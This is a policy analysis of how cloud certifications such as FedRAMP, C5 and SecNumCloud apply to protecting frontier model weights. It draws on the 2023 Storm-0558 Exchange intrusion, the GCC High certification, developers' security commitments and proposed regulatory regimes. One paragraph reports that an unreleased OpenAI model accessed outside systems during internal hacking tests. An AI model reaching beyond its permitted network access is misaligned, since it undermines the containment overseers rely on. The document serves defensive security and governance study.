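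## How certified clouds have fared against state attackers

In May and June 2023, hackers with ties to the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials on a Microsoft cloud service that FedRAMP had certified. The US government asked its Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, to investigate, and Microsoft cooperated. The Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) also draws on interviews with Microsoft's main competitors, which let the Board compare their defences.

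### The Exchange Online intrusion

The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts around the world. The organizations included the State and Commerce Departments, three think tanks and four foreign government bodies. The individual victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

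When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, which other services accept as proof of who the person is. The system signs tokens with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and used it to forge tokens. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, Exchange Online, its email service for businesses and governments, also accepted the forged tokens. The Board concluded that the key and the flaw together gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

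The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June the department's security team saw odd activity in its mail systems, and the next day an alert the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft.

The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. The Commerce Department did not have one, and when Microsoft switched on the extra logging there, it recorded only activity from then on. Microsoft first gave Commerce 21 June as the date the hackers had taken data, but later records showed that they had had access since at least 6 June.

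### What the Board found

The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had meant to retire the stolen key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm for keys that were too old, so the stolen key, which dated from 2016, still worked in 2023. It also had no check to catch tokens that its own system had never issued.

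Microsoft investigated 46 explanations for the theft of the key, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer. When the Board finished its work in March 2024, the company still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key, though it thought an insider unlikely. Storm-0558 had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, but Microsoft had no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions. Microsoft published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realized that it had no evidence for it. It did not correct the post until March 2024, and until then customers were judging their own risk from a mistaken account.

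The Board made 25 recommendations. Several of those for cloud providers would also help a developer that stores weights with them.

| What went wrong | What the Board recommended | Benefit for a developer storing weights |
|---|---|---|
| A seven-year-old key still worked | Replace keys automatically and often, for example monthly | A stolen key would soon stop working |
| One key could sign tokens for many customers | Tie keys to individual customers | A key stolen from elsewhere would not open the developer's account |
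| Microsoft accepted tokens it had not issued | Record each token and check it against the record | A forged researcher login would fail |
| Most victims lacked detailed logs | Log all access, including the provider's own, at no extra charge, and keep the logs for six months | The developer could look for unusual reads of its files |
| Microsoft could not trace the theft of the key | Keep logs of access to keys for at least two years after the keys expire | Investigators could establish what else the thief had reached |

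Each technical measure that the Board proposed for identity systems was already in use at one or more major providers. Google, for example, had rebuilt its identity system after a 2009 breach, part of a campaign that investigators have linked to the same group. Cost and technical immaturity are therefore weak reasons for leaving these measures out of a certification scheme.

The Board also found that the government's compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". A competent assessor could have checked every required control without objecting to the old key, which suggests that the requirements were more at fault than the assessor. The Board asked NIST to update its catalogue of controls, and asked FedRAMP to re-examine older certificates for widely used services, set up special reviews by government experts for high-impact cases,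 and demand better logs.

### What has changed since

Microsoft has changed some of its practices. The Board noted that the company had recently stopped charging extra for detailed logs. Rob Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had already seen significant effort to improve Microsoft's foundations. He wrote this in April, only weeks after the Board finished, so it is an early impression. Microsoft says it has made stronger isolation and the redesign of older systems a company-wide priority since 2023.

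FedRAMP's 2026 redesign fits the Board's recommendations less well. The Board wanted FedRAMP to strengthen the values it sets for AU-2, the control that determines which events a provider logs. FedRAMP has since withdrawn most of the values it set within controls, so providers may now have more freedom over their logging.

The Board also wanted American providers to report every suspected state attack on their infrastructure or corporate systems. FedRAMP sought public comment on revised incident rules before issuing the 2026 rules, as Crowell's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* describes. The 2026 definition covers only federal customer data, so a provider would not have to report under it that a state had broken into its corporate network and learned how its identity system works, unless that data was at risk.

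### What similar access would mean for weights

Microsoft is confident that Storm-0558 entered only Exchange Online, but the Board found that the stolen key could also have given access to other cloud applications that accepted it. It is unclear whether those included the storage services that a model developer would use. An attacker who could forge a login to such a service would have the same access as one of the developer's researchers.

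With the same six weeks of access, a thief could copy more data than the volume of email suggests. Copying all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 in that time would require a rate of about 430 kilobytes per second, which might not stand out on a busy commercial cloud. Under the limit of 400 kilobytes per hour in RAND's SL3 example, the thief could copy only about 400 megabytes in six weeks, or less than 0.03% of the model.

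Two-person approval may protect less against this kind of attack than against a dishonest employee. If both approvals go through the same identity system, a thief who can forge tokens can pose as both people. A developer should therefore make at least one approval depend on a separate system that the cloud provider does not run.

### A Russian intrusion into Microsoft's own network

In January 2024, while the Board was still working, Microsoft disclosed that another group, Midnight Blizzard, had entered some of the company's most sensitive corporate email accounts. The US government attributes the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Nearly two months later, Microsoft added that the group had also reached some of the company's source code and internal systems. The Board did not investigate this intrusion but took it as further evidence that Microsoft had not yet fixed its weaknesses.

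The Russian group entered the company's own network, and the disclosures did not describe a theft from customers' cloud storage. A cloud service's certificate may cover little of such a network. But source code stored there can help an attacker find flaws in the service, and email can reveal which employees have access to what. A developer that examines only the certified service would miss this route to its weights.

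Both groups probably belong at OC4 or above on RAND's scale, since they worked for states and had years of experience. The Exchange Online intrusion still depended on mistakes the Board considered avoidable. It shows that a state can breach a certified cloud without using its rarest methods, but it gives little indication of how a well-run cloud would fare against the same group.

### How GCC High got its certificate

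FedRAMP's handling of another Microsoft service, GCC High, raises doubts about the assessments themselves. GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government work. In March 2026 ProPublica described how GCC High was certified, drawing on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after a private firm assessed it. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts and decrypts data as it moves between servers. They said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Microsoft called the request too difficult for the whole suite, so the reviewers started with Exchange Online and never got further. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions,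 FedRAMP ended the process because it still could not tell how the service protected its data.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and its representative blamed FedRAMP for not setting a standard for the diagrams. A reviewer told Justice officials that the team had found a problem each time it managed to see inside part of the system, so the missing evidence probably mattered, though a missing diagram does not prove that any data travelled unencrypted.

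A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. The new team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High, but found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still certified GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks. Microsoft says that it has met the conditions and that FedRAMP never shared the team's criticism with it.

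The team's main reason was that refusal would disrupt agencies already using the service. FedRAMP's rules had let agencies adopt it during the review, which made refusal more disruptive each year. The Justice Department also considered the cloud better than the old government-run data centers, so refusing the certificate would not necessarily have made its data safer. Still, an AI developer relying on this certificate would have relied partly on the service's popularity. The developer could see the listing on FedRAMP's public marketplace but might never see the cover report.

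The review also missed that engineers in China had helped maintain GCC High through the escort arrangement. This mattered to the Justice Department, a customer, whose officials learned of it from ProPublica's reporting.

### Assessors paid by the provider

Cloud providers hire the firms that assess them for FedRAMP. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, which both assessed Microsoft's GCC High, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because a firm might be unwilling to criticize a paying client in an official report.

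Kratos stands by its recommendation of GCC High and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder and placed the firm on a corrective action plan, which Kratos disputed. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. It adds that auditors should record problems as formal findings. That would be better for customers, because they see the formal report but not private warnings.

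Providers can also mislead their assessors. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee. It accuses the employee of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and telling colleagues to conceal the platform's true state during demonstrations. The employee has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors have not charged, says it reported the matter itself.

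### Who reads the evidence

GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. The White House, by contrast, had said in 2024 that FedRAMP must be able to analyze and validate providers' security claims.

Agencies do not always use the security information available to them. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies for *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) and found full continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. The Department of Veterans Affairs could not show that it collected or reviewed audit logs for either of its systems. The State Department, whose logs had exposed Storm-0558, could not show that it had reviewed the provider's security reports for one of its two systems.

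GAO's sample is too small to represent the whole government, and an agency that cannot produce evidence of a review may still have carried one out. But the results fit earlier audits, including one in 2023 in which GAO examined six security practices at four other agencies and found that no agency had fully implemented all six. A frontier developer has a stronger reason than most agencies to read its provider's reports, but FedRAMP's rules do not entitle it to receive them.

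FedRAMP has few people to check what providers submit. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) reported that the GSA technology service responsible for FedRAMP had, as a whole, lost 67% of its staff since January 2025. ProPublica puts FedRAMP's own staff at roughly two dozen and its annual budget at $10 million, the lowest in a decade, while the program issues certificates at a record pace. The workload had already been growing. A GAO audit covered by ExecutiveGov (2024) found that agencies' use of FedRAMP rose 60% between 2019 and 2023 and that some providers had submitted incomplete documents.

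GSA replies that FedRAMP has undergone significant reforms and now has stronger oversight. The automated evidence that 20x requires could help a small staff monitor more services. Automation would help less with a case like GCC High, where reviewers could not get a clear account of how the system worked.

FedRAMP does enforce some simple requirements. In the summer of 2026 it tested whether certified providers answer messages to their security inboxes. Some did not respond even after FedRAMP asked their agency customers to help reach them. FedRAMP (2026) listed providers that would lose their certificates on 5 August unless they submitted a plan to correct the problem. In November FedRAMP (2026) announced another round. A provider that does not read its security inbox could miss an outsider's warning that someone is copying a customer's files.

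### SecNumCloud and C5

These findings all concern FedRAMP, so they do not show whether the European schemes assess services better or worse. FedRAMP's critics had internal memos and government audits to work from. The public would not usually learn from a decision like ANSSI's on S3NS whether an assessor had struggled to get evidence, and customers have to obtain C5 reports from the provider.

C5's auditors also work for the provider, and because the BSI does not review their reports, no public official can demand a missing diagram. ANSSI makes the SecNumCloud decision itself, which should help, but FedRAMP also had the final decision on GCC High and relented once enough agencies depended on the service.

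### Leaks of model weights

The two leaks of leading models that RAND cited in 2024 began with copies the developers had deliberately given to outsiders, not with a break-in at a cloud provider. Meta had given the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted them online. Mistral's chief executive attributed the 2024 leak to an employee of a customer with early access. A stricter cloud certificate would not have stopped a recipient from sharing the weights. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, took technical documents rather than weights.

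None of these cases involved the theft of frontier weights from a certified cloud, and RAND identified no such theft. But RAND's account ends in 2024, so it would not include one that occurred or became public between then and December 2026.

### What the record can show

Even a complete list of public cases would be weak evidence that weights are safe. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a state that steals a model has good reason to keep quiet. If five thefts had occurred and each had a 20 percent chance (an invented figure) of becoming public, there would still be about a 33 percent chance that none had become public. The Exchange Online case might have stayed hidden for longer if the State Department had not paid for extra logs and written its own alert.

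The breach record cannot show how many break-ins certification prevents. Measuring this would require comparing certified clouds with similar uncertified ones, but nearly all of the largest providers are certified. These providers also store the data that states most want, so a simple count of breaches could make certification look harmful even if it helped.

The Board's comparison of providers is better evidence about the certification scheme than a single breach that resulted largely from one company's decisions. Google and Amazon had protections for their identity systems that Microsoft lacked, although all three sold certified services to the government. Buyers therefore could not use certification to tell the stronger providers from the weaker one on the controls that mattered most in 2023. A developer choosing a cloud would have learned more by asking each provider how often it replaced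 its signing keys.

### AI tools and weaker attackers

The 2023 intrusion also predates AI models that can do much of the work of finding software flaws. In 2024, RAND rated a lone professional much less likely than an organized group to find and use an unknown flaw. If a model supplies the expertise that the lone professional lacks, that gap should narrow, and a cloud whose certificate was designed with ordinary criminals in mind would face attacks that RAND expected mainly from organized groups and states.

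Microsoft suspects that Storm-0558 may have found the flaw in Microsoft's token checks by trial and error. AI agents are well suited to such repetitive work, so a weaker group might now find a similar flaw. That group would still need a signing key, and it is unclear how much an AI model would help it get one, because nobody has established how Storm-0558 got Microsoft's.

Cloud providers can use the same tools to search their own code, and when they find a flaw they can often fix it for every customer at once. Customers struggle to judge whether their provider is keeping up. The Board found that providers do not always disclose flaws in their infrastructure when customers don't need to act, and recommended that they disclose all of them. Without that information, a developer has to rely on periodic assessments, which may be months old by the time an attacker finds a new flaw.

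## Security rules written for model weights

Officials wrote FedRAMP, SecNumCloud, C5 and EUCS without considering model weights. Rules aimed at weights come mainly from AI developers and, since 2025, from European and Californian law. These rules make the developer responsible for protecting the weights, so the developer has to work out how much its cloud provider's certificate helps to meet them.

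### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the safety standard it activated in May 2025.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay, quotes the list of attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop. The list includes activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. It also includes state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not states that plan an attack specifically on Anthropic.

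ASL-3 does not require protection against the most dangerous insiders. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the company widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the amended version excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. ASL-3 therefore resembles RAND's SL3 but is weaker on employees, because SL3 does not exclude sophisticated insiders.

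The essay interprets Anthropic's promise about corporate espionage as covering the large cloud companies, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If so, Anthropic would have to protect its weights from the owners of the machines they run on. A cloud certificate could not help much with that, because its purpose is to give customers reasons to trust those same companies. But Anthropic may have meant only rivals trying to break in from outside. A cloud company caught stealing from a customer would also lose far more than a model is worth to it. The provider's individual technicians are a more realistic worry, and the policy's wording doesn't make clear whether the promise covers them.

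Anthropic mentions RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry. It thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or could automate AI research. For automated research, it also wants protection from malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. But it does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the company used to promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

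The recommended level also depends on politics, because Anthropic would not require developers to defend against actors bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. This exemption could save a great deal of money if the regime worked, but it would leave weights exposed to any member that cheated by spying, which is easy to deny.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its nearest security deadline is 1 July 2027, which may be too late. By then, it is due to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The public roadmap omits the list, so outsiders cannot tell which improvements might be missing. Anthropic itself describes security as a matter of the weakest link, so a single unfinished improvement could be enough for a thief to exploit.

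The company has begun to test stricter arrangements. By October 2026 it had built prototype versions of its main research systems without outside network connections, mostly to measure the loss of productivity. It did little on the physical security these systems would also need. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but in October it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. It also added physical security goals as it builds more of its own data centers, where it could not rely on a cloud provider's certificate for the building.

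Confidential computing seems to have had lower priority. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of using it throughout model development as a candidate project, but in April the company chose two other projects (*Previous goals*, 2026).

None of these rules gives a cloud certificate a formal role. The measures that Anthropic planned for ASL-3 include approval by several people for any access to weights, decoy weights to catch intruders, and regular audits of the company's own cloud settings, but they do not include a cloud provider's certificate.

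Independent checks on the policy are also limited. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but this review does not test whether its security works. Anthropic must also get outside reviewers for a Risk Report, its regular account of dangers and safeguards, if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information. It chooses these reviewers for their knowledge of dangerous AI capabilities and need not include anyone who knows how to inspect a data center. By contrast, a C5 auditor preparing a Type 2 report tests a provider's security controls over several months.

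### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI ties security to two levels of capability. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the April 2025 version, finds that High capability in biology and chemistry, in hacking or in AI self-improvement triggers security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level.

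Nevo objected that OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Because OpenAI does not name the attackers its security must withstand, a customer or regulator cannot tell whether a certified cloud would meet its standard.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. OpenAI tightened network access and permissions in its research systems, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the framework. Nobody stole weights, but the same network limits would also restrict someone trying to steal them. The limits apply to research systems, which a cloud provider's certificate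 normally leaves the developer to secure.

Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels more directly. Nevo points out that its 2025 framework called for only SL2, which is not meant to stop insiders, for a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. But it recommended SL3 and SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

A developer's target also differs from what it has achieved. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a rare outside estimate in *Security* on 30 May 2025. She thought most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were still far behind (Thiergart, 2025). Her estimate was a personal impression from working with the companies and is now 18 months old. Security at some of them has probably improved, but no independent body rates developers against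 RAND's levels.

Thiergart also said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, which no cloud certificate covers. But she expected developers to reduce this.

### Europe's duty to protect the model

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, but it does not define "adequate". Because the duty covers physical infrastructure, a developer that rents accelerators is responsible for the security of data centers it does not run. A SecNumCloud qualification or C5 report would be useful evidence of that security.

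An EUCS High certificate would still leave a frontier developer to show that its weights were adequately protected, because Article 55 of the AI Act has no presumption of compliance for certificate holders. Article 42 has one, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If such a system has a certificate from a scheme under the EU Cybersecurity Act, as EUCS would be, regulators presume that it meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

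Most large developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories must write a security goal that names the attackers their measures are meant to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers they expect. The third draft asked for at least RAND's SL3, but the drafters removed that reference, which gives developers more freedom to decide whether to count states among those attackers.

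The Code is much more specific about measures. It calls for developers to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt stored copies, restrict physical access and use confidential computing where appropriate, though they can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The register may be the most valuable measure because it covers forgotten copies, which cloud assessors have no reason to look for. The Code also calls for an initial report within five days of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights. Under FedRAMP's rules, a provider need not report such a theft if no federal data was involved.

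### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, and how they use national and international standards. A developer could mention its provider's FedRAMP certificate in the framework, but the law does not require a certificate or make one sufficient.

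SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, but it lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own published framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable. It may also encourage companies to promise less, because a developer that commits to SL4 and reaches SL3 could be in more legal trouble than one that promises only reasonable precautions.

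The law requires developers to report unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could secretly copy a model without anyone being hurt for years, and the developer would have no duty under that provision to report the theft.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit both SB 53 and the European Code. Regulators in California and the EU will therefore read much the same account of its security. The law in both places doesn't require an assessor to test that account against a fixed list of controls, as FedRAMP and SecNumCloud do for cloud providers.

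### The American rule that used FedRAMP High

The US government briefly tried to apply a cloud security standard to advanced AI. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies seeking standing approval to run large numbers of these chips abroad had to meet conditions that included FedRAMP High security.

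Those data centers would mostly have held no US federal data, so the rule in effect adopted the list of controls without involving the agencies that normally receive the evidence of compliance. It would have given chips and weights a reasonable minimum of ordinary security, but it would not have added limits on outgoing data or two-person approval for copying weights, because neither is on the High list.

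The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The decision was part of a change in export policy and does not show whether FedRAMP High was a suitable standard. If the rule had stayed in place, officials would have had to rewrite the condition in 2026, when FedRAMP dropped the label.

### An overlay for weights

A government could keep an existing catalogue of controls and add the controls that model weights need, instead of relying on a general certificate. The SL5 Standard is the most developed attempt at this. It closes more of the gaps in cloud certification than any other proposal, because it covers the developer's staff, the readable copy of the weights in accelerator memory and the amount of data that can leave.

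Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that this does not mean they endorse it. Their involvement makes the rules more likely to be workable for developers, but it also gives the companies a say in how strict the rules are. Outside firms that assess clouds for FedRAMP could check compliance with much of the standard because they already know the NIST catalogue. They would need new skills to test a shielded rack or an accelerator's memory isolation.

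An online companion, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, lets readers add sets of controls for specific threats. One set treats AI models as insider threats, and another assumes that the construction firm cannot be trusted. Two more are still marked as placeholders, so no regulator could adopt the standard in its current state.

NIST has its own project, COSIS, which was called COSAiS until October 2026. The name changed after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays and names model weights among the components they may cover. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the overlay for developers as a mapping from existing controls to NIST's earlier guidance on secure software development and on managing the misuse of models.

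That overlay would be easy to adopt and could give FedRAMP official wording for protecting weights. But because it would map to existing good practice, it is unlikely to require isolated networks or new hardware, so it would help more against criminals than against the attackers the SL5 Standard is designed to stop. Progress has also been slow. NIST published the concept in August 2025, and the draft it lists is a January 2026 outline about predictive AI, such as systems that forecast outcomes or sort job applications.

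### Classified clouds

The US Defense Department approves commercial clouds by Impact Level. Level 5 covers the department's more sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, Level 6 starts from FedRAMP High and adds three further sets of requirements, including one for classified information. When two sets conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one.

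Both levels would fix weaknesses that matter for weights. Level 5 requires a provider to physically separate government customers from private ones. At Level 6, the provider's staff need security clearances and the service runs on a separate classified network. The department's own officials decide which services qualify, so a developer would not have to rely only on an assessor that the provider pays.

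A private developer cannot simply rent this protection, because the separation exists to keep out commercial customers, including companies that train chatbots for the public. The developer would need a government sponsor and, at Level 6, cleared staff. Thiergart considers American clearances too slow for the AI industry and notes that a very high share of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. A developer might have to bar some of its best engineers from working on its best model, or wait for them to be cleared.

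Impact Levels also place few restrictions on how the developer does research. Cleared researchers could still be allowed to download the weights, and neither level was designed around limiting how much of a model may leave. Microsoft's digital escorts worked on clouds that the department had approved, so official approval did not guarantee competent supervision. Even Level 6 covers information only up to Secret, whereas RAND's SL5 includes measures equivalent to those for Top Secret intelligence.

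### Facilities built with government help

Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation, and doubts that anyone will build one without the US government. Nevo's plan begins with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. The pilot sites could also house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it needed much stronger protection.

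Full-size sites would follow, owned by the government and run through partnerships with companies, as the Energy Department's national laboratories are. Nevo expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes a national program over two to three years, although the largest sites might take longer. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test strategically important AI systems every quarter with physical break-ins, manipulation of staff and previously unknown software flaws. These tests would be far closer to a real state attack than a cloud assessor's penetration test is.

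This approach could close nearly all the physical gaps in the cloud schemes, because the builders would design the walls, power supply and networks around weights from the start. Such a site would depend on people as much as any other. Thiergart warns that frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert, and that the strict separation of information common in government programs would reduce productivity too much. Remote access would make the site easier to staff but would also give attackers another way in.

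Government ownership also changes whom a developer has to trust. A developer worried about Chinese intelligence may gladly accept federal guards and testers, but it would then depend on the same government both to provide its premises and to judge whether they were secure. A European developer would be unlikely to choose an American federal site, so Europe would need its own facility or have to do without one.

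Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organizations that may eventually need the top two levels to plan now for whatever takes longest, such as buildings, staff vetting and supply chains. The advice is sensible even for a developer that never moves into a government site.

| Alternative | Gap it would close | Who could assess it | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard | Developer's staff, readable weights in chips, outgoing data | The developer's own security officer accredits the site in version 0.1; outside firms could check much of it | High; facilities and chips take years |
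| NIST overlay for developers | Lack of official controls for weights | Firms that already assess against the NIST catalogue | Low to adopt; NIST lists no draft yet |
| Impact Levels 5 and 6 | Shared buildings, weakly vetted cloud staff and, at Level 6, outside networks | Defense Department | Needs a sponsor; clearances slow down hiring |
| Government-backed facility | Most physical weaknesses | Government agencies, with simulated state attacks | Tens of billions of dollars; pilots first |

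A developer could combine several of these, for example by applying an overlay to its ordinary inference clusters and running its most capable unreleased model at an isolated site. The overlay looks like the best first step because it needs no new building and would improve security against more common attackers in the meantime.

### What happened when other industries had to comply

Nevo gives two reasons to doubt that developers will pay for enough security on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not. Mandatory standards could correct both problems, but they could also produce a lot of documentation without making models much safer.

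*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines rules for American industries that handle dangerous materials or sensitive data. It covers nuclear plants, chemical sites, hospitals, electricity companies, card payments and government contractors, including the FedRAMP rules. It also draws on interviews with 17 people, few of whom worked for AI developers at the time.

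The American health sector shows that a legal duty to protect data does not ensure that organizations protect it. The law requires healthcare organizations to protect patients' records, but for years the responsible department relied mainly on their self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, and many organizations lacked basic protections.

The Pentagon likewise let defence contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules until a 2019 audit found that some lacked multi-factor login or did not handle software flaws properly. Many contractors now have to pass an independent assessment before winning a contract. Both cases count against rules under which a frontier developer publishes a framework and then reports on its own performance.

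Independent assessment can fail as well. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools used to check businesses missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. One security expert told researchers that detailed rules can become a "check-the-box" exercise, but a security manager preferred them because they were easier to understand and follow. Flexible rules let a company choose measures that suit its site, but an inspector then has to judge whether those measures are good enough.

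Chemical regulation shows the benefits of flexible security rules and the risk of neglecting them. High-risk sites had to meet 18 security objectives but could choose how, and inspectors helped them improve their plans. The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and it has been unable to enforce the rules since the program's legal authority expired in 2023. A standard for model weights would become outdated much faster than one for chemical tanks.

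Nuclear power regulation is perhaps the closest analogue for the top of RAND's scale. Plants cannot operate without a licence, which the regulator can suspend or revoke. The regulator also defines the attackers that a plant must be able to resist and tests its guards with mock assaults, which makes it harder for a plant to pass on documents alone. Unlike a plant's secrets, however, model weights may have to be used to answer millions of requests a day from the public.

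The study does not establish that any of these regimes reduced theft or sabotage. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which approach produces the best security. An audit that finds missing protections proves that companies were breaking the rules, and adding those protections probably helps, but the audit does not measure how many attacks this prevents. The evidence supports mandatory rules with independent inspection over self-certification, but it gives much less reason to think that such rules would stop a state attacker.

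Inspection would be easier to organize for frontier AI than for hospitals. The health department once had 60 investigators for more than a million organizations, or over 16,000 organizations each. A regulator with 60 specialists for a dozen frontier developers could assign five to each company. It would be harder to find people who could recognize a weakness that a state attacker could exploit, and to pay them enough to stay.

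### Designs for an AI security regime

The RAND researchers outline three compliance regimes for developers and a looser option based on voluntary cooperation. The strictest regime would need a new law. Under it, a federal institute would require developers training models with more than 10^26 calculations to defend their weights against states. Basic controls would roughly match SL3, and further objectives would correspond to SL3 and SL4. Government teams would test the defences, and developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours.

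Penalties for the worst violations would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to a share of annual revenue such as 2 percent. At that rate, a company with $5 billion in revenue would reach its $100 million cap after 18 days. For developers that spend billions on computing power, the institute's power to halt training would probably be a stronger incentive than the fine.

The threshold is less convincing because training computation, though easy to count, is only loosely related to danger. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the model could fall into a lower tier with much weaker security. The law would need a way to add models to the higher tier based on what they can do.

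A second design would extend FedRAMP to AI developers whose models federal agencies use. Mitch and colleagues note in a footnote that agencies can already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved clouds, without those companies applying the full set of controls to their internal development environments. An extension could address this gap by bringing the research cluster and its copies of the weights under assessment.

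A FedRAMP requirement would reach only developers that want federal business, and overly strict rules would drive some of them away. The proposed tiers depend on the sensitivity of the agency's data and the impact of a failure, so a model that answers harmless questions about park opening hours might be placed in a low tier even if its weights could help someone build a weapon. FedRAMP would have to grade the model's own capabilities as well. The program is already short of staff and would struggle to take on this work without new money and specialists.

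The third design leaves certification to an industry consortium, as the payment card companies do. Developers know their own systems best and could start without waiting for Congress. But card companies can refuse to do business with a shop that ignores their rules, and AI developers have no comparable power over one another. The electricity industry also began with voluntary standards, and some companies did not follow them until Congress made penalties possible in 2005.

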